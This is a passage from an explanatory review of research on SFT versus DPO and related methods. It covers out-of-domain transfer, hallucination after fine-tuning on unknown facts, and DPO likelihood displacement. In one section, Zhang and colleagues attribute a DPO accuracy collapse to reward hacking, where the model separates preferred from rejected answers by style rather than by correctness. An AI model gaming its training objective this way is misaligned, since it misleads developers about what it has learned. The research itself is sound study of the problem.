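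The judge adds further uncertainty. Its agreement with the annotators partly reflects chance, since two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 between the judge and the annotators. The annotators, who didn't need to know anything about engineering or cooking, also agreed weakly with one another (0.25 on engineering and 0.30 on cooking), so much of the difficulty lies in deciding which answer is more helpful.

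A judge may also miss that a model has carried its training style into the wrong domain. When a user asked why recipes call for vegetables under a roasting turkey, the starting Llama model's answer was about flavouring the gravy. After SFT and DPO on engineering questions, its answer was about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that judges reward the logical explanation in such answers and give too little weight to whether they suit a cooking forum.

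### Summaries of news articles and unsafe requests

The same study included a larger shift, from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. All the preference pairs came from Reddit.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO | 85.17 | 38.29 | 41.10 | 40.10 |
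| DPO without SFT | 89.87 | 58.09 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO | 87.72 | 68.50 | 87.78 | 66.90 |

Adding DPO to SFT nearly doubled Llama's gap between domains, from 23.50 to 46.88 points, although its news summaries improved slightly. SFT alone is therefore preferable if the model should perform equally well in both domains, but there is a small reason to add DPO if only the news summaries matter.

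In this test, Llama scored almost 20 points higher on news when it was trained with DPO alone than when it first had SFT on Reddit. It scored higher still when the SFT data included news summaries, even though none of the preference pairs were about news. This fits the idea that the model could apply what it had learned from Reddit preferences to news once it had learned what a news summary should look like.

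OLMo's scores show how unreliable such comparisons can be. After SFT on Reddit alone, DPO on Reddit pairs gave a Reddit score of 41.10. When the SFT data also included news, DPO on the same pairs gave 87.78. This 47-point difference on the in-domain test suggests that some OLMo runs hardly learned the task, so their small gaps are weak evidence about generalisation.

In the third shift, which concerned safety, the researchers trained the models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. The score was the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. Skipping SFT helped here too, at least with KTO. Llama's score on violence rose from 32.90 to 70.50 after KTO alone, but only to 35.50 when SFT on cybercrime came first. However, SFT before KTO improved Llama's news summaries.

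PPO barely changed OLMo's safety scores, so the model still scored about 12 points higher on violence than on cybercrime.

### Pseudo-labelling and its cost

Karouzos and colleagues also tested pseudo-labelling, which creates training data for a new domain without asking people for preferences. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three answers to each question from the cooking forum. They then paired each of these, as the preferred answer, with the original forum answer, as the rejected one. SFT used only the larger model's answers, while DPO used the pairs.

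Pseudo-labelling raised Llama's win rate on cooking questions to 76.04% with SFT and 75.52% with DPO. Training now included cooking questions, so these gains are not out-of-domain transfer. The engineering forum was now the unseen domain, and the win rate there rose from 54.59% to 72.79% with SFT and 72.76% with DPO. Training on the larger model's cooking answers produced a higher win rate on engineering questions than training on human engineering answers had. For Llama, SFT and DPO gave almost the same results once both used the larger model's answers.

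Part of the improvement may come from the judge's preference for the larger model's style. In a check on the synthetic cooking pairs, the judge preferred the larger model's answer to the forum answer 97.5% of the time. The main test uses the same judge and also compares the trained model's answers with forum answers. Pseudo-labelling trains the model towards the larger model's style, so the model could score higher without giving better advice.

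Pseudo-labelling also made the models repetitive. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured semantic diversity (one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text). Diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 when DPO followed, but fell to 0.07 for both methods after pseudo-labelling. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football rules all began "The article discusses". SFT reached about the same win rate on news summaries with 10% of the synthetic examples (83.68%) as with the full set (83.37%), so more data was not the reason for the high scores.

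### Short factual questions

DPO shows a clearer advantage when every question has a known answer. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built FactualBench from a Chinese online encyclopedia, with 177,714 training questions and 3,462 test questions. They never divided questions from the same encyclopedia entry between the training and test sets, so a model could not pass the test by memorising facts from the training questions.

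Their method is meant to make a model use knowledge it already has. The model answers each training question eight times, at a setting that makes its answers vary. A second model checks these against the known correct answer. Correct and incorrect answers to the same question form preference pairs, and DPO trains the model on them. A question that the model always answers correctly, or always incorrectly, produces no pairs.

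The SFT versions learned from the same model's correct answers, so the comparison is useful because neither method had to learn an unfamiliar writing style. The table gives results for Baichuan1-Chat, which had already learned to follow instructions. The last column averages five other tests: two sets of questions that tend to provoke false answers, a multiple-choice exam, a test of spotting false answers, and a test of general skills.

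| Training | FactualBench (in-domain) | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.24 | 42.35 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question | +3.09 | +0.93 |
| SFT, all correct answers | +4.13 | −0.44 |
| DPO | +10.05 | +3.96 |
| SFT, then DPO | +6.50 | +3.54 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | +8.92 | +3.13 |

DPO did better than SFT on both measures, and adding SFT before DPO did not improve DPO's average. However, SFT followed by DPO scored higher than DPO alone on two of the five tests, TruthfulQA and HaluEval. SFT alone produced a small gain outside FactualBench, mostly from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot false answers.

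The amount of data does not explain DPO's lead. A version of DPO that used 12,949 questions and 96,737 pairs gained 9.13 points on FactualBench, while SFT with one answer to each of 115,798 questions gained 3.09. Unlike SFT, DPO trained on the model's incorrect answers as well as its correct ones. The two methods also used different learning rates, and results can depend heavily on training settings.

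Including incorrect answers in training may help the model learn correctness separately from style. When a model already answers a question correctly 60% of the time, SFT trains it to give that answer more often, but also makes everything else about the answer's wording more likely. A preference pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one in much the same style, so the main consistent difference is correctness and DPO is less likely to change anything else. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument, describing SFT as a signal in only one direction. Their accuracy results fit this explanation but do not directly show what changed inside the model.

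### Who wrote the answers?

Zhang and colleagues then changed the source of the training answers for a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The other five tests are the same as before.

| Source of the answers | SFT, in-domain | SFT, other tests | DPO, in-domain | DPO, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen itself | −0.84 | −0.63 | +2.54 | +2.15 |
| Baichuan | −6.30 | −15.07 | +1.90 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4 | −5.89 | −26.68 | −0.52 | −0.68 |

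DPO with Baichuan's answers improved Qwen's accuracy on FactualBench, the in-domain test, almost as much as DPO with Qwen's own answers, but it brought almost no benefit on other tests. DPO did better than SFT with every source of answers, mainly because it harmed performance much less.

SFT probably did much of its damage by changing the form of the answers. The training answers from GPT-4 were short sentences. After SFT on them, Qwen's score on HaluEval, where a reply with no recognisable verdict counts as wrong, fell from 52.30 to 9.69. Its score on the multiple-choice exam fell only from 80.85 to 79.85. If SFT had removed much of Qwen's factual knowledge, the exam score should have fallen further.

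In-domain gain and out-of-domain loss appeared together more clearly in Baichuan. SFT on GPT-4's answers raised its FactualBench score by 7.62 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 13.74 points.

DPO can also sharply reduce accuracy when the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources. In one version, Baichuan was trained to prefer GPT-4's answers, which were meant to be correct, to its own incorrect ones. Its FactualBench accuracy fell from 48.24% to 5.40%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reward hacking, in which a model finds an easy way to satisfy the training objective without learning what the developers intended. When all the preferred answers share one style and all the rejected answers share another, the model can learn to distinguish them by style instead of factual accuracy.

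Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found a similar effect in longer answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones, which should have made the preferred answers more accurate. After DPO, however, the share of correct sentences on in-domain questions fell from 49.19% to 39.43%. The share rose to 77.53% when the model wrote both answers without the document, and to 59.43% when another model wrote both.

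### Longer answers and factual precision

Longer answers create a problem that short questions avoid. One answer can contain both true and false sentences, and ordinary DPO rewards or penalises all of them together. The log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of an answer:

$$\log \rho_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

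Mask-DPO labels each sentence as true or false, then computes the DPO loss using only the true sentences in the preferred answer and only the false sentences in the rejected one. This way, the model is no longer pushed towards a false sentence because it appeared in a mostly accurate answer. On in-domain questions, masking raised the share of correct sentences from 68.44% with ordinary DPO to 77.53%.

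Gu and colleagues trained the model on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. The in-domain test used new topics, and the out-of-domain test asked for biographies. These are the main results, with the number of facts averaged over answers:

| Test and scorer | Before | After Mask-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, ANAH-v2 | 49.19% | 77.53% | +28.34 |
| In-domain, FactScore | 19.43% | 25.56% | +6.13 |
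| Biographies, FactScore | 30.29% | 39.39% | +9.10 |
| Correct facts per biography | 16.83 | 12.16 | −4.67 |
| Incorrect facts per biography | 31.57 | 15.24 | −16.33 |

With FactScore, which did not label the training data, the gain was larger on biographies than in-domain. Comparing the first and third rows would suggest that most of the benefit stayed in-domain, but ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the model had learned to score well on it.

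The biographies became more accurate partly because the model stated fewer facts. It stated about half as many incorrect facts and over a quarter fewer correct ones. This is an improvement for a reader who wants to trust each sentence, but it would look like less of one on a test that gives credit for every correct fact. The experiment shows that DPO's gains can transfer to a new kind of question, but it did not test SFT, whose gains might transfer too.

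### A wider comparison, and a change of answer format

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared SFT with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on LLaMA-7B, an older model. They trained it on general instructions and safety data, then tested it on new sets of instructions and on summaries of Reddit posts. For the instructions, a larger model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer.

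All the methods had similar factuality scores in-domain, but out-of-domain, DPO and KTO scored highest and SFT scored lowest. KTO scored higher than DPO when tokens were sampled with little randomness, and DPO scored higher with more randomness.

The judge agreed with people on 77.6% of factuality decisions. Its score measures completeness as well as truth and counts ties as successes, so an answer can score well by matching a mediocre reference. DPO also had more training, since it started from the finished SFT model and then learned from further instruction and safety data. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the extra training. The engineering and cooking experiment has the same limitation. *Self-Memory Alignment* avoids it by starting SFT and DPO from the same model.

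*Metis-SPECS* (2025) tested a different kind of shift, a new answer format, in a model that handles images as well as text. DPO learned more slowly in-domain than SFT but transferred better to the new format. This fits the evidence from text models that SFT's largest performance losses often come from applying a trained format where it does not belong. It is weaker evidence on whether DPO would preserve knowledge on an unfamiliar topic.

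### What could reconcile the results?

The source of the preference pairs is the best-supported explanation, because two research groups varied it within their own experiments and saw large effects. People wrote both answers in the engineering pairs, whereas the model being trained wrote both in the pairs that gave the strongest factual results. DPO may therefore have transferred poorly from the engineering forum because its data was off-policy. Off-policy data cannot explain why SFT raised OLMo's cooking score by 7 points, since the SFT data came from the forum too.

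The starting model may explain that gain. Llama and OLMo were pretrained models that had not yet learned to answer questions reliably, and SFT on any forum could teach them the general style of a helpful reply. Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Baichuan1-Chat had already learned this, so SFT could add little and could easily narrow the way they answered. If so, SFT should transfer better from a pretrained model than from one that already follows instructions, and DPO's advantage should be smaller for pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on pretrained models. None of these experiments shows how much model size matters, and Karouzos and colleagues tested only models with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

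The same DPO training can look successful when measured by factual accuracy but unsuccessful when measured by helpfulness. After DPO on Baichuan's answers, Qwen was 1.90 points more accurate on FactualBench, but on a separate set of general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model only 39.19% of the time. The forum experiment measured helpfulness, so it could have missed an improvement or decline in accuracy.

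The kind of shift also matters. Whether an answer is true does not depend on the forum where someone asks the question, so a preference for answers that the model is more likely to have right can still help on a new topic. A preference for detailed technical explanations may suit an engineering forum but not a cooking forum. Even when truth is the only criterion, the distance between topics matters. Gu and colleagues divided their training topics by how close they were to the test topics in Llama's internal representations. DPO on the nearer group brought the share of correct sentences to 73.43%, compared with 68.94% for the farther group. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point, so topics that are close in one model's representations may not be close enough in another's for training to carry over.

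## Why can more question-answering data make a model less accurate?

Additional training questions can reduce accuracy when their answers are facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In tests with short factual questions, SFT on such facts made models worse at recalling facts they had learned in pretraining, both on the trained topics and on new ones. The two main explanations are that the model may learn to give answers that its stored facts do not support, and that the new facts may interfere with similar ones it already stores.

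### Unknown facts and the habit of guessing

SFT raises the probability of the dataset's answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. Suppose the training question is "Where is Benedict located?", the answer is "Hubbard County", and the model has never learned this fact. Training then rewards a confident answer that the model's knowledge doesn't support. According to the hypothesis, the model learns to guess in general, even on questions it could have answered correctly.

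Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an early controlled test of this idea. They used EntityQuestions, a set of closed-book questions built from Wikidata entries, and PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google. To estimate what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's default answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

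- Highly known (24% of questions): the default answer was always correct.
- Maybe known (23%): the default answer was sometimes correct.
- Weakly known (17%): the default answer was never correct, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was correct.

The table shows test accuracy after SFT on 6,142 questions from a single category. The early scores were measured when accuracy on a separate development set was highest. None of the test facts appeared in training.

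| Training questions | All test questions, early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes through the unknown questions, the model gave wrong answers about almost half of the facts it had known best. Training on maybe-known facts, which the model only sometimes got right, gave the highest overall accuracy, ahead of training on highly known facts, because it improved the model's answers to other questions of the same kind.

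The harm depended on how long training lasted. The model learned known facts quickly and unknown facts slowly, so at the early stopping point it had learned few of the unknown ones. Removing them from a mixed training set then made almost no difference to the early score, but a large difference after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

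$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$ terms are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned so far. If half the training set is unknown, the formula predicts a loss of about 4 points once the model has learned that half. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained kinds. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at saying who founded a company, though the two questions have little in common. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea of a general guessing habit. They tested only one model and left DPO to future research.

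### Five levels of knowledge mastery

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues extended the experiment to five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and varied the amount of training data. They also used EntityQuestions. The training questions and the in-domain test covered ten topics about places, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. The out-of-domain test covered the other 14 topics, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. All the questions had the same source and format, so the two tests differed mainly in topic.

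The researchers measured how well each starting model had mastered each fact. They wrote 21 incomplete sentences per topic, such as "The birthplace of [person] was", and had the model complete each one ten times. They then sorted the facts into five classes by the share of the 210 completions that contained the right answer. They trained each fine-tuned model on facts from one class, in a single pass.

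Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, and then usually fell. It fell steeply when the facts were unknown to the starting model: Llama-3-8B scored 8.86 points lower in-domain after training on 1,920 unknown facts than after training on 240. For facts that the starting model completed correctly 25–50% of the time, accuracy fell by less than 2 points with the same increase in data. The paper's headline figure of a 14% drop compares training on 240 of these partly known facts with training on 1,920 unknown ones, so it combines the effects of the amount and type of data.

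The best number differed among the Llama-2 models, so 240 is not a general limit. In one set of runs, Llama-3-8B's accuracy even rose slightly, from 53.97% to 55.22%, when the number of best-known facts increased from 240 to 1,920.

With 1,920 examples, the type of fact made a large difference:

| How often the starting model completed the training facts correctly | 8B, in-domain | 8B, out-of-domain | 70B, in-domain | 70B, out-of-domain |
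|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 52.9 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| 25–50% | 57.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 |

Llama-3-8B scored lower after training on unknown facts than after training on moderately well-known ones, by 12 points in-domain and 7.5 points out-of-domain. Poor transfer cannot fully explain this, because it would not lower the in-domain score. The generalisation gap (the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score) would hide the problem, because it was −0.8 points for the model trained on unknown facts and 3.8 points for the better model.

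The in-domain and out-of-domain scores are similar partly because Ye and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each of the five classes of test facts and gave each class equal weight. This allows a fairer comparison between topics that the starting model knew to different degrees. If every question counted equally, the 8B model trained on facts it already knew moderately well would score about 44% in-domain and 30% out-of-domain.

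The 8B and 70B columns cannot be compared directly, even with equal weighting, because each model's classes depend on what that model already knew. The 8B model did not know 18,456 of the training facts, while the 70B model did not know only 12,530, so the larger model's unknown facts were probably more obscure. The test classes differ in the same way. The 70B model's lower in-domain scores therefore do not mean that it knew less about places.

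Training on unknown facts reduced accuracy more for moderately known test facts than for well-known ones. On in-domain test facts that the 8B model completed correctly 25–50% of the time before fine-tuning, accuracy was 55.0% after training on unknown facts and 75.6% after training on moderately known ones. On the best-known test facts, the two scores were 83.5% and 90.7%.

All these comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they do not measure transfer. The starting model completed the best-known facts correctly more than 75% of the time, so a score of 83.5% may be an improvement. Accuracy fell as the number of unknown training facts rose, which is the evidence of harm.

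### How far did the model's predictions move?

Ye and colleagues next compared the fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B with the starting model, using KL divergence. The calculation had four steps.

1. They selected the in-domain test facts that the starting model knew best, because its answers to other facts depended too much on the wording of the prompt. For each topic they used the incomplete sentence that worked best, and kept completions in which the answer came near the beginning.
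2. They took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely first tokens and looked up the starting model's scores for the same ten. Without this restriction, words such as "the" would have dominated the comparison, since pretrained models often write them before an answer.
3. They rescaled each set of ten scores into probabilities that add up to one.
4. They computed the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's probabilities from the starting model's.

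Suppose there were only two tokens, and the starting model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence would be 0.10 if fine-tuning changed these to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.83 if it changed them to 0.2 and 0.8.

The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose as the set grew further. Ye and colleagues attribute the high initial divergence to unstable training on too little data. The later rise was largest for the two least-known classes of training facts. Accuracy on the best-known test facts fell as the divergence grew.

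This correlation does not show that the change in predictions caused the errors. A model that starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right must have changed its predictions, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The measure also covers only the first token and only in-domain facts, so it cannot explain the out-of-domain losses.

### Undoing part of the training

The next experiment tested cause more directly, by changing weights and observing the effect. Ye and colleagues calculated how much each weight had changed relative to its original size:

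$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight before fine-tuning and $s_i$ is the weight afterwards. The researchers then restored weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed most in relative terms. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after training on 1,920 examples. The first row differs somewhat from the averages given earlier.

| Weights restored | Unknown facts, in-domain | Unknown facts, out-of-domain | Middling-known facts, in-domain | Middling-known facts, out-of-domain |
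|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 49.4 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| 1% | 46.7 | 50.8 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Restoring 20% of the weights to their values before SFT raised accuracy in both domains. When the model had been trained on unknown facts, accuracy rose by almost 10 points in-domain and 5 out-of-domain. Some of the starting model's knowledge had therefore survived SFT, but some of the weight changes were preventing the model from using it.

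After restoration, the model could recover accuracy on other facts and still keep most of the new facts it had learned. It could recall 16.6% of its 1,920 previously unknown training facts before restoration and 15.2% afterwards. For the model trained on facts it already knew moderately well, restoration raised accuracy on the training questions from 83.4% to 89.1%.

Restoring 20% of the weights reversed about 92% of the total relative change, which measures each weight's change as a proportion of its starting value. A weight that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 has a relative change of 0.2, although its absolute change is 500 times as large. Much of the reversed total may therefore come from weights that were close to zero. The paper describes up to 90% of the updates as unnecessary, but this does not mean that 90% of the weights,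 or 90% of the training, did nothing useful.

The collapse at 60% is further evidence against that reading, because accuracy was near zero even though less than 2% of the total relative change remained. Restoring every weight would bring back the starting model, which could answer many of the questions. The mixture probably failed because the old and new weights no longer worked together.

Restoring randomly chosen weights for comparison would show whether the most-changed weights are especially harmful or whether any partial return towards the starting model helps. The best share to restore also varied. With 240 best-known training facts, restoring 20% of the weights lowered in-domain accuracy from 54.0% to 46.5%. A developer would need to choose the share using a separate set of questions, because choosing it on the test questions would exaggerate the benefit.

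### Guessing or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and then tested possible causes. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other facts the model knew well before training rose to 93% within the first two passes, as the model learned the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall like this when the model trained only on known facts.

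Unknown facts do more damage when they contain realistic names than when they contain random identifiers, which would not be expected if the cause were a guessing habit. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while identifiers reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

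This result also counts against the idea that accuracy falls because new facts use up limited storage, since a million identifiers should take up space too. The researchers favour a third explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones the model represents in a similar way. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of name and identifier, and 10.3 for realistic names. The drop was larger when the starting model's internal representations of the invented places were closer to those of real cities.

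A simplified model of memory explains why resemblance would matter. Let $k$ be the internal representation of a subject, such as a city, and $u_y$ the output direction for an answer $y$. When the model learns a new fact with answer $a$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two subjects have similar representations. The last factor is small for a random identifier, so the same lesson does little harm. The model is most likely to lose a fact when the correct answer had only a small lead over its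 rivals, which fits the larger losses on moderately known facts in the Llama experiments.

Interference could also explain why Gekhman and colleagues found smaller drops in accuracy on new kinds of question, whose subjects may overlap less with those in training. However, Kaplan and colleagues only used invented facts about which country a place is in, so they did not directly test whether interference affects questions about founders or authors. A guessing habit could also be selective, because a model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name but treat random identifiers as a separate case.

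Other results suggest that models do learn something about when to answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a finding that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses given for unfamiliar facts in its training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Either mechanism could cause this increase.

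Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence from longer answers. They used a larger model to break training answers into individual claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could consistently recall each one. They then built three training sets that differed in the share of factual claims the model knew. Each set had the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. One test asked for biographies of 500 people:

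| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Replacing the half-known training set with the fully known one cut unsupported claims from about 6,500 to 2,500, but also removed over a third of the supported ones. The model became more reliable partly by answering less often. Since all three training sets contained the same number of refusals, the known claims must have affected when the model refused. Perhaps when ordinary answers contain only known claims, the model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge. Unknown claims in those answers would obscure that rule. This supports the idea that learned answering habits affect accuracy alongside interference.

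Accuracy was almost the same for training sets with 50% and 0% known claims, so it did not change smoothly with the share of known claims. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of knowledge.

### Can training avoid the loss?

Stopping early or removing unknown facts can limit the loss of accuracy, but both also limit what the model learns. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both at the early stopping point and after 50 passes through the data, but the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%.

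Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation: they trained the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and then used a KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to the copy's as it learned new facts. Accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points, compared with about 15 under ordinary SFT, and the model learned almost as many new facts. With LoRA, accuracy on old facts was close to that of ordinary SFT. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also preserved old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

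Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, kept all the training questions but gave less weight to those the model could not answer. They asked each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with the options in ten different orders, and sampled ten answers for each order. They called a low share of correct answers a "conflict" with the model's knowledge, although the model may simply not know the fact. After sorting the questions by this share, they divided them into four equal groups and minimised a weighted SFT loss:

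$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, o)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ its options, $a$ the correct answer and $R$ the weight. The least-known group had a weight of 0.1, the next 0.5, and the two best-known groups 1.

Llama3-8B averaged 27.2% on six medical tests after training on only the least-known quarter of the data, compared with 54.4% after training on a random quarter. On MedQA, it scored 25–29% whether or not the starting model had known the answers. That is close to chance, so the model had apparently almost stopped using its knowledge to choose between options. Three of the four models tested scored highest after training on the second-best-known quarter, which again suggests that training works best on facts the model partly knows.

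After medical training, the researchers tested two models on questions about history, engineering and law:

| Training | Mistral-7B, average | Llama3-3B, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 51.7 | 47.6 |
| SFT without the least-known quarter | 52.0 | 48.9 |
| KaFT | 54.0 | 49.5 |

Ordinary SFT improved out-of-domain accuracy here, even though its training data included the questions the models knew least about. Both models were pretrained, and SFT may have made them better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. KaFT's further gain of about 2 points is less certain. Each subject had only 250 questions, so a three-subject average has a standard error of almost 2 points.

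Removing the least-known quarter of the questions did not always help. When Zhong and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on history, engineering or law instead, removing these questions lowered the model's average across the three subjects by 1.9, 0.5 and 1.3 points, respectively, compared with ordinary SFT. Giving them less weight raised the average by about 1 point in each case, so questions that do great damage when a model is trained on them alone can still be useful in a small proportion.

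## Why can DPO make the preferred answers less likely?

DPO trains a model only to widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Other answers then become more likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, often occurs on training questions and also appears on new questions from the same dataset. It is harmful when the answers that become more likely are worse than the preferred one. Few researchers have tested whether it lowers accuracy on datasets not used in training.

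### The margin and its gradient

Suppose a question has only three possible answers: a preferred one, a rejected one and one that nobody rated. The table shows a reference model and two possible results of training.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Unrated | DPO loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.095 |
| Outcome B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.095 |

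In outcome A, the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected answer falls to a twentieth. The margin between the two log-ratios is ln 0.5 − ln 0.05 = ln 10, or about 2.30, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095, even though most of the probability is now on the answer that nobody rated. In outcome B, the preferred answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's falls to a fifth. The margin is again ln 10, so the loss is the same, although a developer would clearly prefer B.

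The gradient shows when training leads towards A. For one pair, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad c = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The factor $c$ is large when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

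$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $\eta\beta c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. The overlap is large when the same weight changes make both answers more likely or both less likely. If it were zero, the step would always make the preferred answer more likely. Whether the loss causes displacement therefore depends on how the model represents the two answers.

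### Which pairs cause displacement?

DPO can make the preferred answer much less likely even when it trains on a single question with one-word answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that contained a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

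| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
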